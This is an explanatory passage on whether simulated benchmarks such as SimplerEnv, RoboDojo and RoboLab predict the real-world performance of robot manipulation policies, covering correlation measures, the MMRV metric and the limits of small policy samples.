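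The visual matching protocol copies one real scene by placing a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and giving the objects textures taken from photographs. The variant aggregation protocol averages a policy's results over several versions of the scene with different backgrounds, lighting and other details. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports that simulated results correlated strongly with physical results over about 1,500 rollouts, and that visual matching tracked the physical results more closely than variant aggregation did.

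Visual matching copied the scenes used in the physical tests, so we should expect it to predict their results well. The average over variants might predict results better in a test across many different kitchens, so this doesn't mean that fixed conditions are generally better at predicting physical performance.

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when physical scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It can change a lot with small errors if the policies perform similarly. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the policies, so it treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like one between a good and a bad policy. SimplerEnv's designers therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

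$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of policies. $V_{ij}$ is the difference between the physical scores of policies $i$ and $j$ if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. A lower MMRV is better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three measures because they reveal different kinds of error.

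Ten policies have both simulated and physical scores in RoboDojo, which allows a rough comparison of fixed and varied conditions. The table gives the correlations between the policies' overall physical scores and three of their simulated scores. All of these scores include partial progress.

| Simulated score | Pearson, ten policies | Pearson without π0.5 | Spearman, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|
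| All five categories | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Generalisation, standard scenes | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Generalisation, varied scenes | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

Ten policies are not enough to show whether varied or standard scenes better predict physical scores. The varied scenes seem to predict better when all ten are included, but π0.5 scores far higher than the others on the physical robots, and without it the standard scenes have the higher Pearson correlation. Most of the other policies also score close to zero in varied scenes, so their scores there differ little.

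The MMRV for the overall simulated score is only about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, nine of the ten policies have physical scores between 0 and 12 out of 100, so putting them in the wrong order can't raise the MMRV much. InternVLA-A1 has one of the largest errors, ranking second on the physical robots but eighth in simulation. Of its 13 physical successes, 11 came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles, so the mix of tasks affects the physical ranking as well.

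Chen, Chen and colleagues used different tasks for the simulated and physical parts of RoboDojo, and trained each policy separately on physical demonstrations. The correlations between simulated and physical results therefore compare policy designs more than individual trained policies, and a better simulator wouldn't necessarily raise them.

The same task can run under different rules in simulation and on a physical robot. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the physical robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each rollout at a fixed time limit, while an operator decided when to stop the physical rollouts. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the physical recordings, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's, so the time limit probably explains the gap. The team has no such explanation for another task, placing a kiwi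 fruit in the middle of the table, where the physical robot also did better.

RoboLab uses 120 simulated tasks to test policies trained only on physical data, so developers can't raise their scores by training on its scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, π0-FAST in 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 in 7.2%, π0 in 5.0% and a policy based on PaliGemma in 3.4%. *RoboLab* reports that overall scores correlate with those on a physical benchmark. That correlation is based on at most five policies, so a different result for one of them could change it considerably. It also doesn't show that success on a particular simulated task predicts success on a physical one. RoboArena's evaluators also found π0-FAST better than π0, but two tests would agree on the order of a single pair half the time by chance.
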